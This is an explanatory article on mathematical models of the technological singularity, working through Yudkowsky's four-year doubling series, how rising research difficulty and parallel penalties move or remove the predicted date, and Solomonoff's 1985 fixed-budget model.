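# Research time per doubling in models of the technological singularity, and how it moves the date

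## Subjective time, doubling time and the four-year argument

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress, in most accounts driven by artificial intelligence, becomes so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function goes to infinity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the term in 1983, and Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with popularizing it.

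Most writing on the technological singularity is verbal argument, but a smaller literature uses models to calculate a date. Many of these models share one mechanism. Computers get faster because people do research on them. If AI systems running on those computers took over the research, faster computers would speed it up, and the next improvement would come sooner. The models count their dates from the handover, the moment when AI systems take over the research. The simplest model needs only a few lines of arithmetic and puts the singularity four years after the handover.

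### Calendar years and subjective years

The arithmetic starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Writers on the singularity usually treat it as a law about speed, which is a simplification because a chip with twice the transistors does not automatically run twice as fast. Some also use a doubling time of eighteen months instead of two years, but the form of the argument is the same with either figure.

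The other quantity in the argument is subjective time, meaning time as the researcher experiences it. A human lives one subjective year per calendar year, while a mind running as software at twice human speed lives two. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews from March 2024 in which five AI researchers were asked to imagine AI copies of their colleagues that think 30 times as fast as a human. Such a copy would live 30 subjective years in one calendar year and finish two years' worth of thinking in about 24 days. The calendar time a task takes is its subjective time divided by the mind's speed relative to a human's.

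### The argument of 1996

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, combined these two ingredients in a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, which he announced on a mailing list on 18 November 1996. A revised text, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dates from May 2001. It opens with the question of what happens to a two-year doubling time once computer-based AIs are doing the research.

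The four-year argument starts by restating Moore's law twice. The blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) reproduces the three versions in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every "two subjective years of work". The first version describes doubling in calendar time. The second adds the claim that work, rather than the passing of time, causes the doubling. The third measures that work by the time the worker experiences, so a faster worker finishes earlier. Nearly all of the remaining argument follows from this third version.

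Suppose AI researchers reach human equivalence and initially run at human speed. They need two calendar years to double the speed of computers. They then move onto the new machines, where they experience two subjective years per calendar year, so the next doubling takes one calendar year and the one after that six months.

| Doubling | Researchers' speed (human = 1) | Subjective years needed | Calendar years needed | Calendar years since handover |
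|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3rd | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 5th | 16 | 2 | 0.125 | 3.875 |
| 10th | 512 | 2 | 0.0039 | 3.9961 |

The last column approaches 4 and never passes it. An endless list of waits can have a finite total because each wait here takes half of the time left before year 4. The first doubling takes two of the four years, the second takes one of the remaining two, and so on, so some time always remains. Algebra gives the same result. If the total is S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, then halving every term gives S/2 = 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is the original sum without its first term. So S/2 = S − 2, and S = 4.

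Yudkowsky's series converges because each wait is a fixed fraction of the one before. Waits can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. In the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, for example, the third and fourth terms together exceed ½, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on without end, so the sum grows past every limit.

The two years at the start of the list are the research time per doubling, w, which is the number of subjective years a workforce of fixed size needs for the first doubling after the handover. With constant difficulty, the waits for successive doublings are w, w/2, w/4 and so on, which add up to 2w. Any finite w therefore leads to a singularity, after three years if w is eighteen months and after twenty if w is ten years.

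Four years is also partly a product of counting in steps. In the table the researchers stay at their old speed until a doubling is complete and then jump. In a later essay, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, let the speed rise smoothly instead. Write y for the subjective time the researchers have lived through and t for calendar time. Their speed is the rate at which y grows, and Moore's law makes that speed exponential in y, which in suitable units gives

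dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t).

The logarithm goes to infinity when t reaches the constant C. With a doubling every two subjective years, this happens 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, calendar years after the handover. Replacing the steps with a smooth curve therefore still gives a singularity, but more than a year earlier.

The researchers see computers double in speed every two subjective years, as their human predecessors did. Because the doublings never end, the researchers live through an unlimited number of subjective years before the limiting calendar date. In Yudkowsky's picture, an inhabitant of such a civilisation would notice only that the planets were moving more and more slowly across the sky.

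The 1996 argument also gave a date, 2021. Yudkowsky calculated it from the computing speeds of the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the human brain's raw processing power. The date therefore depends on a forecast of when machines would match people. The four-year series starts only once they have, so an error in that forecast would not affect it. Yudkowsky later dropped both the date and the series. His website describes everything dated 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete" and adds that the singularity of interest there "has little to do with Moore's Law".

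### Faster minds and smarter minds

Chalmers calls this argument the speed explosion and credits it to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Solomonoff set it out in his 1985 article *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, whose equations assume a fixed research budget. The speed explosion is easy to confuse with the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good started from a machine that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good's argument sets no timescale, so intelligence would climb whether each successive machine took a month or a century.

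Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, and doesn't count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. The two can also happen together. If a machine somewhat smarter than a human could, in two subjective years, build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor could do the same, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four calendar years. The timetable in this combined case comes entirely from the gain in speed, so it would be the same if each successor were 1% more intelligent instead of 10%.

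By 2008 Yudkowsky thought the speed explosion left out the interesting part of the problem. He observed that a chimpanzee has roughly a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but four years of chimpanzee thought do not equal one year of human thought. Leaving out differences in intelligence makes dates easier to model, because speed has a unit and intelligence has no agreed one. It also means that the four-year series does not account for how smarter researchers, as opposed to faster ones, would change the pace.

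### What the infinity means

In a model, a "singularity" is a finite date at which some modelled quantity, such as computing speed, goes to infinity. The word has also taken on meanings far from mathematics. In a 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky traced its meaning from a function going to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a breakdown in anyone's ability to understand the future, and then back to infinities. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg lists nine meanings in use in *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

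Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg counts few, if any, supporters of literally infinite progress, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is unsure whether anyone working in the field believes in it. Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics, or merely a finite supply of energy, would stop the process. Sandberg answers critics who dismiss the models because they contain infinities by comparing them to theories in physics. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, and physicists take these to mark where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model is likewise a sign that some factor missing from the equations will take over before that date.

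One such date has just passed. In *Doomsday*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Population was close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, with a typical error of 7%. In that formula, each doubling takes about half of the remaining time, as in Yudkowsky's series, and population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to *Time*'s 1960 report, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. When the day came, a little over eight billion people were alive. According to Sandberg, the formula fitted well until about 1970, and population has doubled only a little more than once since then.

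A model can match two thousand years of data and fail soon after publication, long before it nears its predicted infinity. It can also fail late enough to be useful. Ord points out that if the real ceiling lies many orders of magnitude above the starting level, a curve with a singularity may describe nearly the whole climb, even though it fits for only a short time. In the four-year series, computers are a thousand times faster about a day and a half before the end of year 4, and a million times faster two minutes before it. Someone who believed that physics allows at most a thousandfold gain would still get the date of that gain right to within two days by answering "four years". If the limit were a factor of four, the process would end after three years, and the singularity would be a poor guide to it.

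### What the four years take for granted

Physical limits affect the end of the series. Its other assumptions have to hold from the first doubling onwards.

AI labour has to replace the effort of the whole industry. Giving engineers faster computers would have a much smaller effect, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008 with a thought experiment about Intel. He guessed, as an outsider, that restricting Intel's engineers to computers from 1998 might lengthen the doubling time from eighteen months to nineteen, and that giving them sealed machines from 2018 might shorten it to seventeen. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real obstacle. By contrast, if the engineers themselves ran as software and received chips from six doublings ahead, the calendar pace of progress would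 rise 64-fold.

To get that result, Yudkowsky had to assume that the engineers, their customers and their investors all run on the same chips, that their robots and sensors speed up in step, and that better chips make each mind faster instead of allowing more minds to run side by side. He calls this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It also cannot include a step with a fixed calendar length, such as the time a wafer spends in a factory, because an infinite series of waits of at least one day each has no finite sum.

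The remaining assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which the historical record cannot confirm or rule out. Human researchers have always lived one subjective year per calendar year, so the data fit a law about subjective time exactly as well as a law about calendar time. Yudkowsky remarked that they also fit a law about orbits of Mars. Common sense suggests that doublings depend on researchers' work rather than on orbits. But the industry that kept up the two-year doublings was free to hire more people whenever progress got harder, so each doubling may have taken more research than the last even though the pace stayed steady. One reason to expect such an increase is what economists call the "fishing-out effect", in which the easier ideas are found first.

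The cost growth factor, g, is the research needed for one doubling divided by the research needed for the previous doubling. In Yudkowsky's series, g equals 1. If g is larger, the researchers still become twice as fast with each generation of machines, but each doubling also requires more research than the last, so the time between doublings no longer halves.

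## When each doubling needs more research than the last

Suppose each doubling of computer speed needs one and a half times as much research as the one before (g = 1.5). The first doubling after the handover still takes two calendar years. The second needs three subjective years of work, which researchers running at twice human speed finish in a year and a half. The third needs four and a half subjective years, which take 13.5 months at four times human speed. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take eight years, twice as long as in Yudkowsky's series.

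Forethought, a research organisation, uses the same numbers, in months instead of years, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report on whether AI systems could improve AI software at an ever faster pace on a fixed stock of hardware. In its toy model, an AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two AI systems. The next doubling takes three papers, which the two systems write in a month and a half, and software efficiency reaches infinity eight months after the handover. These AI systems become more numerous instead of faster, but the arithmetic is the same if two of them working side by side do twice the work of one.

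### The formula and its threshold

Number the doublings from 0. Doubling n needs w·gⁿ subjective years of research. By the time it starts, the researchers run at 2ⁿ times human speed, so in calendar years it takes

w·gⁿ / 2ⁿ = w(g/2)ⁿ.

The date of the singularity, T, is the sum of all these waits:

T = w + w(g/2) + w(g/2)² + …

There is a quick way to find the total. When the first doubling is over, the researchers face the same problem again, except that every wait is now g/2 times as long as it was the first time round. The time still to go is therefore (g/2)T, which means that T = w + (g/2)T, and so

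T = w / (1 − g/2).

With w at two years, g = 1 gives the familiar four years and g = 1.5 gives eight.

This shortcut works only if the total is finite, which requires g to be below 2. With g = 3, it gives minus four years, but the true sum is infinite. The threshold is 2 because each doubling of speed doubles the research completed in a calendar year, so the next wait is shorter if the research it requires grows by a factor of less than 2 and longer if it grows by more. When g is constant and below 2, each wait is a fixed fraction of the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series, so the total is finite.

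| g | Second doubling takes (years) | Tenth doubling takes (years) | Speed reaches a thousandfold after (years) | Singularity after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.77 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.26 | 16.1 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | none |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 25.2 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 77 | 227 | none |

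In every row of the table, w is two years. If each doubling needs 20% more research than the last (g = 1.2), the singularity comes only one year later than it would with constant difficulty, but raising g from 1.8 to 1.9 delays it by twenty years.

At g = 2, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes w calendar years. Speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, for as long as the assumptions hold. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Speed still grows without limit, but only as a power of the time since the handover. With g = 4, each wait is twice as long as the one before, so the total elapsed time roughly doubles with each doubling of speed, and speed grows in proportion to time. With g = 3, the elapsed time grows by a factor of about 1.5 for each doubling of speed, and speed grows roughly as time to the power 1.7.

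An exact value of 2 looks like an unlikely coincidence, but Forethought suggests that people might bring it about by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow. Governments reacted similarly during the COVID-19 pandemic, imposing and lifting restrictions. In many countries, this kept the number of people each patient infected close to 1 for long periods, although forecasters had expected it to settle clearly above or below.

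In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), improvements arrive at random moments, at a rate that depends on the capability already reached, and each one multiplies that capability by a random factor above 1. The date of the singularity therefore varies from run to run, but the threshold for having one does not change. If the version without randomness has a singularity, every run has one with probability 1, and otherwise no run does.

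### What the threshold does not decide

In the table, the time for computers to become a thousand times faster changes smoothly across the threshold. With g at 1.9, 2 and 2.1, this takes about 16, 20 and 25 years, though only the first case has a singularity. A millionfold gain takes about 26, 40 and 66 years, so the threshold matters more the further one extrapolates.

The date of the singularity is also a worse guide to when large finite gains arrive if g is close to 2. After N doublings, the time left until the singularity is T(g/2)^N. With constant difficulty, computers become a thousand times faster a day and a half before the singularity, so the two dates are practically the same. With g at 1.9, the singularity is forty years away, but the thousandfold gain comes 24 years before it. The forty-year figure would badly mislead anyone who expects physical limits to stop the process at a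 factor of a thousand.

A process with no singularity can be far faster than a process with one. Forethought works through a case, equivalent to a g of about 2.16, in which the first doubling of AI software takes three days. Each later doubling takes longer than the last, but about 30 still fit into the first year, a billionfold improvement. By contrast, a process in which g is 1.5 and w is 200 years takes 200 years to complete its first doubling and reaches infinity after 800.

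### How errors in w and g move the date

T is proportional to w, because w sets the length of the first wait and every later wait is a fixed multiple of the first. If the first doubling needs 1% more research than expected, the time until the singularity is 1% longer, whatever the value of g.

The effect of g depends on how close it is to the threshold. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by 2 gives

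T = 2w / (2 − g),

so T is inversely proportional to the distance between g and 2. Halving that distance doubles the wait, which is why the step from 1.8 to 1.9 turns twenty years into forty. A 1% rise in g takes 0.01g away from the distance, and this raises T by about g/(2 − g) per cent. At g = 1 the result is 1%, the same as for a 1% error in w. At g = 1.5 it is 3%, and at g = 1.9 it is 19%. These percentages hold for very small changes. A full 1% rise from 1.9, to 1.919, moves the singularity from 40 years to 49.4, an increase of more than 23%, because the sensitivity itself grows along the way. A rise of a little over 5% removes the singularity altogether.

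If g is above 1, a given percentage error in g shifts the predicted date more than the same error in w. w would matter more only if doublings became easier over time, with g below 1. Even then, the stepwise formula could not give a date earlier than w, because the first doubling has to happen before any speed-up begins.

Uncertainty about g can also make the average wait infinite, even if the forecaster is certain that the singularity will come. Suppose a forecaster takes w to be two years and regards every value of g between 1.5 and 2 as equally likely. The chance that the singularity takes longer than t years is then 8/t, for any t above eight. The median date is 16 years after the handover, but there is a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 80 years and a 1% chance that it exceeds 800. Each tenfold extension of the range of waits included adds about 18 years to the average, so the average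 grows without limit. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whenever the range of possible values extends to the threshold, with some probability density there, the chance of a very long wait falls only in proportion to 1/t. The median is therefore a sensible summary of such a forecast, unlike the mean.

Ord uses the same mathematics to warn that models of this kind are extremely sensitive near the border between one type of growth and another, while the available measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy. Measured values close to the border are therefore weak evidence of which type of growth will follow.

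### A small workforce at the handover

In the examples so far, the first doubling takes two years of work by the whole industry. AI systems that can do every research task might at first be too few, or too expensive to run, to match that effort. If their combined labour at the handover is a fraction f of the industry's, the first doubling takes 2/f years instead of two. If f is one tenth, w is 20 years, and with g at 1.5 the singularity comes after 80 years instead of eight.

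Doubling n in this case takes (2/f)(g/2)ⁿ years. The fraction f affects every doubling time equally, so each doubling still takes g/2 times as long as the one before. A smaller workforce therefore delays the singularity in proportion, but whether there is one still depends only on whether g is below 2. In practice, an industry would be unlikely to replace its engineers with AI systems that did a tenth of the work. If the humans stayed on, the first doublings would come at close to the old pace, and the AI systems would take over most of the work as they sped up. The threshold would still be 2, because a constant human contribution becomes negligible next to labour that keeps doubling.

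Estimates of f differ widely. Forethought considers the possibility that the first suitable AI systems will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer's computers could already support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so on this estimate f would be far above 1 and w correspondingly short.

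But research speed probably wouldn't rise in strict proportion to the size of the workforce at that scale, because many researchers would be trying the same ideas at the same time. If human researchers take six months to double the efficiency of AI software, strict proportion would mean that a workforce a thousand times as large takes about four and a half hours. Forethought's rough estimate of the doubling time soon after the handover is a month or two.

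### Smooth growth

In the smooth version of the model, speed rises continuously instead of in jumps. The research needed per doubling rises in proportion to S^β, where S is the speed already reached (S = 1 at the handover) and β, the difficulty exponent, is the base-2 logarithm of g. Each doubling of S therefore multiplies the research needed by 2^β = g.

Researchers at speed S complete S subjective years of work per calendar year, and progress of a given proportion costs S^β times as much as it did at the start. The proportional growth rate is therefore k·S/S^β, where k is the growth rate at the handover. Multiplying by S gives the rate at which speed itself rises:

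dS/dt = k·S^(2 − β).

For β below 1, the solution is

S = [1 − (1 − β)kt]^(−1/(1 − β)).

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/((1 − β)k), where S becomes infinite. The natural unit for this date is the initial e-folding time, 1/k, which is the time that speed would need to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72, if it kept its initial growth rate. In that unit,

T = 1/(1 − β).

β is below 1 exactly when g is below 2. At β = 1, the equation becomes dS/dt = kS, which describes exponential growth.

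The dates from this formula are slightly earlier than the stepwise ones. An initial pace of one doubling every two years corresponds to an e-folding time of about 2.9 years. With g at 1.5, β is 0.585 and T is 7.0 years instead of 8. With g at 1.9, T is 39 years instead of 40. The gap stays close to one year, or half of w, for every g from 1 up to the threshold, so it hardly matters unless the date is early.

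The gap arises because "two years" means something different in each version. In the stepwise version, it is the length of the first doubling. In the smooth version, it is how long a doubling would take if progress stayed at its pace at the handover. Progress accelerates from then on, so the first doubling takes less than two years (1.74 years if g is 1.5). If the smooth curve is instead set so that its first doubling takes exactly two years, the two formulas give identical dates, because each later doubling takes g/2 times as long as the one before in both versions.

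The predicted date depends on how the initial doubling time is defined. Li and colleagues give an example in which it is 4.5 months and dS/dt is proportional to S^1.39. The singularity comes after 16.65 months if 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, and after 19.00 months if it is the time the first doubling actually takes. Two forecasters who agree on every assumption about research could therefore publish dates more than two months apart.

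Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, solves the smooth equation for a range of exponents and points out that we cannot tell from past growth which exponent is right. While humans do the research, their ability stays constant, so the model produces exponential growth under every exponent, and one can always choose the remaining constant to match the observed trend. Estimating β therefore requires data other than the trend in computer speed, possibly the number of researchers it took to keep that trend going.

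### Converting between g, β, r and p

Authors use different quantities to describe rising difficulty, and most can be converted into one another. One is the growth exponent, p, which is the power in the equation "rate of improvement = constant × level^p". In the smooth model, p = 2 − β. Growth leads to a singularity if p is above 1, is exponential if p is 1, and follows a power of time if p is below 1.

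The returns to research, r, is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that research has to be measured cumulatively because the level of a technology depends on all the work that has gone into it. If a field doubled its workforce overnight, its technology would not be twice as good the next morning. By this measure, 200 people contribute twice as much research in a year as 100 people do.

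To connect r with g, suppose that r is 0.7. One doubling of output then requires 1/0.7, or 1.43, doublings of cumulative research, which multiplies the total by 2^1.43, or 2.69. The next doubling of output multiplies the total by 2.69 again. If each total is 2.69 times the one before, each addition to the total is also 2.69 times the one before, and these additions are the research needed for successive doublings. So g is 2.69, and in general

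g = 2^(1/r), or r = 1/β.

In Forethought's worked example with this value of r, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, g is only 1.26, so the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The formula for T puts the singularity about 2.7 months after the handover.

| g | β | r | p | T in steps, w = 2 (years) | T with smooth growth (years) |
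|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 3.80 | 1.74 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 1.71 | 1.42 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 1.8 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 20 | 19.0 |
| 1.9 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 40 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.42 | none | none |

In terms of r, the smooth formula becomes T = r/(r − 1) initial e-folding times. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If research loses nothing by being done in parallel, the singularity would come after 6 initial e-folding times for r = 1.2 and after 2.1 for r = 1.9.

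Taken literally, a constant r also fixes w. If each doubling requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of g, the next doubling needs g − 1 times all the research done in the field so far. This multiple is 0.5 when g is 1.5, and 1.69 when r is 0.7. In the stepwise formula, by contrast, w and g can be set independently.

All these conversions assume that difficulty rises by the same factor at every doubling. Forethought defends this assumption partly by citing technologies such as transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production over several orders of magnitude. But those examples measure production rather than research, and Forethought concedes that most of its evidence for the rule is speculative or indirect and that an error here could overturn its analysis.

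Sandberg describes a further objection from economists, who argue that knowledge can only grow exponentially. If p is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a future date, and if p is below 1, running the equation backwards shows knowledge starting from zero at a definite date in the past. Economists who find both results unacceptable are left with p = 1. Sandberg replies that the argument requires the equation to hold for all time, and he considers the model too simple for that. Values of p very close to 1 are also hard to distinguish from 1, because growth would look exponential for a long time. In Ord's table of growth laws, p = 0.999 makes the level grow as the thousandth power of time, while p = 1.001 gives a singularity.

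### Faster researchers and more researchers

The equation r = 1/β holds only if doubling the workforce doubles the amount of research done in a given time. When many people work at once, some duplicate each other's work. Economists represent this by raising research effort to a power λ, called the parallel penalty, which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the workforce only doubles the rate of progress.

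Ord shows how λ enters the growth exponent, starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that equation, the rate at which technology improves is proportional to L^λ·A^(1 − β), where L is the amount of research labour and A the level of technology. If AI systems supply the labour and A is their efficiency, a fixed stock of computers runs a number of them proportional to A. Replacing L with A then gives

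p = 1 + λ − β.

A singularity now requires β < λ or, in the stepwise version, g < 2^λ instead of g < 2. With λ = 0.5, the threshold for g falls to 1.41, so the eight-year example with g = 1.5 no longer has a singularity. The returns to research become r = λ/β, so a singularity still requires r > 1.

Whether the parallel penalty prevents a singularity or only delays it therefore depends on what one holds fixed. For a given β, a low enough λ prevents it. For a given r it can only delay it, because the smooth formula becomes

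T = 1 / (λ(1 − 1/r))

in initial e-folding times. With r at 1.5, T is 3 if λ is 1 and 6 if λ is 0.5, and no positive value of λ makes it infinite. An estimate of r from the history of a growing human workforce already includes the effect of duplicated work on that workforce, so a forecaster who then lowers the threshold for g as well counts the same effect twice.

The penalty applies to the number of researchers, not their speed, because a single researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't get in anyone's way. In Yudkowsky's series the workforce stays the same size while each member speeds up, so the original threshold of 2 applies even if λ is low for human teams. Whether there is a singularity can therefore depend on how AI systems use better hardware. Suppose historical data for a field give an r of 0.8, and λ for its human researchers is 0.5. Then β is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and g is 1.54.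 There would be a singularity if AI systems used the hardware to think faster, but not if they used it to run more copies of themselves with the same penalty as humans. Forethought expects AI systems to fall somewhere between human teams and the ideal case, because copies of one system can share what they know more easily than people can.

In each of these versions the research workforce gains only from better technology, and nobody pays for more machines.

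## Solomonoff's 1985 model: research paid for by a fixed budget

In the oldest of these models, Solomonoff (*The time scale of artificial intelligence*, 1985) imagined a sponsor who spends the same sum every year on machines that do computer science. Hall (*Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, 2013) calls this model arguably the first formal mathematical model of the singularity.

Later writers tend to merge Solomonoff's model with Yudkowsky's series. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) presents Yudkowsky's lines about subjective years as a summary of "Solomonoff's law", and Ord credits the 1985 paper with a series of waits of two years, one year and six months, which does not appear in that paper. In Solomonoff's model, researchers grow in number rather than speed, a fixed budget limits how many machines join them each year, and the waits between doublings shrink more slowly than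 in Yudkowsky's series.

### Copying a trained machine

Solomonoff started from a machine that solves problems about as well as a human in several fields, including computer science. Training the first one would be very expensive, but the next would cost very little to train because its owners could copy the first machine's memory. After that, the main expense would be hardware, whose price Solomonoff expected to halve about every four years.

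Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand people were responsible for advances in computer science, so ten thousand copies of one trained machine would come close to matching them. He thought it would take little more than ten years to build that many, partly because the early copies would help make the later ones cheaper. Once the artificial researchers equalled the human ones, the price of computing would halve every two years instead of every four.

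### From two equations to one

Let C be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the handover, when the community is still entirely human. R is yearly spending on machines. Writing C′ for the rate at which C changes, the model is

C′ = R·x

(ln x)′ = A·C.

In the first equation, the community grows each year by whatever that year's budget buys at current prices. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. A community of size 1 doubles x every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173.

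An R of 1 means that one year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community, so with an R of 0.1 it buys a tenth of that.

To combine the equations, rewrite the second as x′ = A·C·x and divide the first by it:

dC/dx = R/(A·C), so C·dC = (R/A)·dx.

Adding up both sides from the handover onwards gives (C² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1). Solving this for R·x and putting the result into the first equation leaves an equation for C alone:

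C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

At the handover C is 1, the term with C² vanishes, and the community grows only at the rate R. Without spending it would stay at 1 forever, but any positive R makes it grow until the C² term dominates. From then on, a community twice as large grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last and C reaches infinity at a finite date.

Computing power per dollar, x, becomes infinite at the same date. For large values, x is proportional to the square of the community's size, C, so the community grows only by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, each time x doubles. Each doubling of x therefore takes about 71% as long as the one before, compared with 50% in Yudkowsky's series. Doubling times shrink more slowly in Solomonoff's model because machines keep the speed they had when the sponsor bought them.

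### A hundredth of the budget

The equation has an exact solution. If R is above A/2, or about 0.087, the singularity comes at

T = 2·arctan(k)/(A·k), where k = √(2R/A − 1).

For smaller budgets,

T = ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)]/(A·m), where m = √(1 − 2R/A).

| R | T in the 1985 paper (years) | T from the exact solution (years) | Community has doubled after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 | 0.9 |
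| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 | 15.1 |

Sandberg repeats Solomonoff's dates, which are five to seven weeks too late, perhaps because Solomonoff solved the equation numerically in small steps. The error does not change the main result that cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long.

The delay is modest because human researchers make computers cheaper whether or not anyone buys artificial researchers. A sponsor with a tenth of the money can wait for prices to fall to a tenth, which takes 13.3 years if they halve every four years. For very small budgets, each further tenfold cut adds close to 13.3 years to T. The budget matters mostly at the beginning, because once the community has doubled, the model reaches infinity within 6.3 years, even if R is tiny.

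A given percentage increase in the budget shortens the time to the singularity by a larger percentage when the budget is already large, but that time never falls faster than the inverse square root of spending. A hundredfold increase in spending therefore always shortens it by less than a factor of ten.

### The date of 2036

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of repeated halving in price would reduce this about a thousandfold, to $100 million in 2025, and he started the model in that year. Spending $10 million a year makes R equal to 0.1, so the model reaches infinity about 11 years later, in 2036.

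Solomonoff thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold within those 11 years, though he didn't expect it to become infinite. In the model, the community passes a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the singularity.

Most of the time from 1985 to 2036 is spent waiting for hardware to get cheaper. If human-level software had existed in 1985 and the sponsor had started spending $10 million a year that year, R would have been 0.0001. The formula then gives 47 years, or a date of 2032. That is only four years before 2036, even though the software would have been available forty years earlier.

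In an afterthought printed with the paper, Solomonoff wrote that his hardware estimate might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. With the same budget and starting year, this would reduce R to between 0.033 and 0.01 and delay the singularity from 11 years after the start to between 15.5 and 21.4 years. But he also thought he had overestimated the amount of machinery needed to match the community, by at least as large a factor. He argued that two scientists working separately produce about twice as much as one, while each part of a single large machine can quickly access the information in all the others. Making a machine n times as large should therefore multiply its scientific output by much more than n, which is the opposite of the parallel penalty. The equations include neither effect, since in them a community twice as large does twice as much research.

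The halving time turned out to be too long, and in a later abstract, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff put it at about 18 months. He wrote that he would be "much surprised" if the singularity took as much as 20 years. With an 18-month halving time and R still at 0.1, the wait after the handover falls from 11 years to 5.6. The wait only roughly halves, even though prices fall 2.7 times as fast, because the yearly budget stays the same.

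### Adding rising difficulty

Solomonoff held difficulty constant. The calculation that follows adds the difficulty exponent β to his equations, and none of its results come from his paper. The research needed to double x now rises in proportion to x^β, so

(ln x)′ = A·C·x^(−β),

while the spending equation stays the same. Dividing one by the other and adding up as before gives

C² = 1 + [2R/(A(1 + β))]·(x^(1 + β) − 1).

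For large x, the community therefore grows in proportion to x^((1 + β)/2). A higher β means a larger community at any given high level of technology, because harder research makes each doubling take longer and gives the sponsor more years to buy machines.

That extra labour only partly offsets the difficulty. Substituting the result for C into the equation for x gives a percentage growth rate for x that is eventually proportional to x^((1 − β)/2). This rate rises without limit if β is below 1 (equivalently, if g is below 2), the same condition as for a workforce of fixed size that speeds up with its computers. At β = 1, growth eventually becomes exponential, at a rate of √(A·R) a year. With R at 0.1, computing power per dollar then doubles every 5.3 years, compared with every four years under human researchers at the start.

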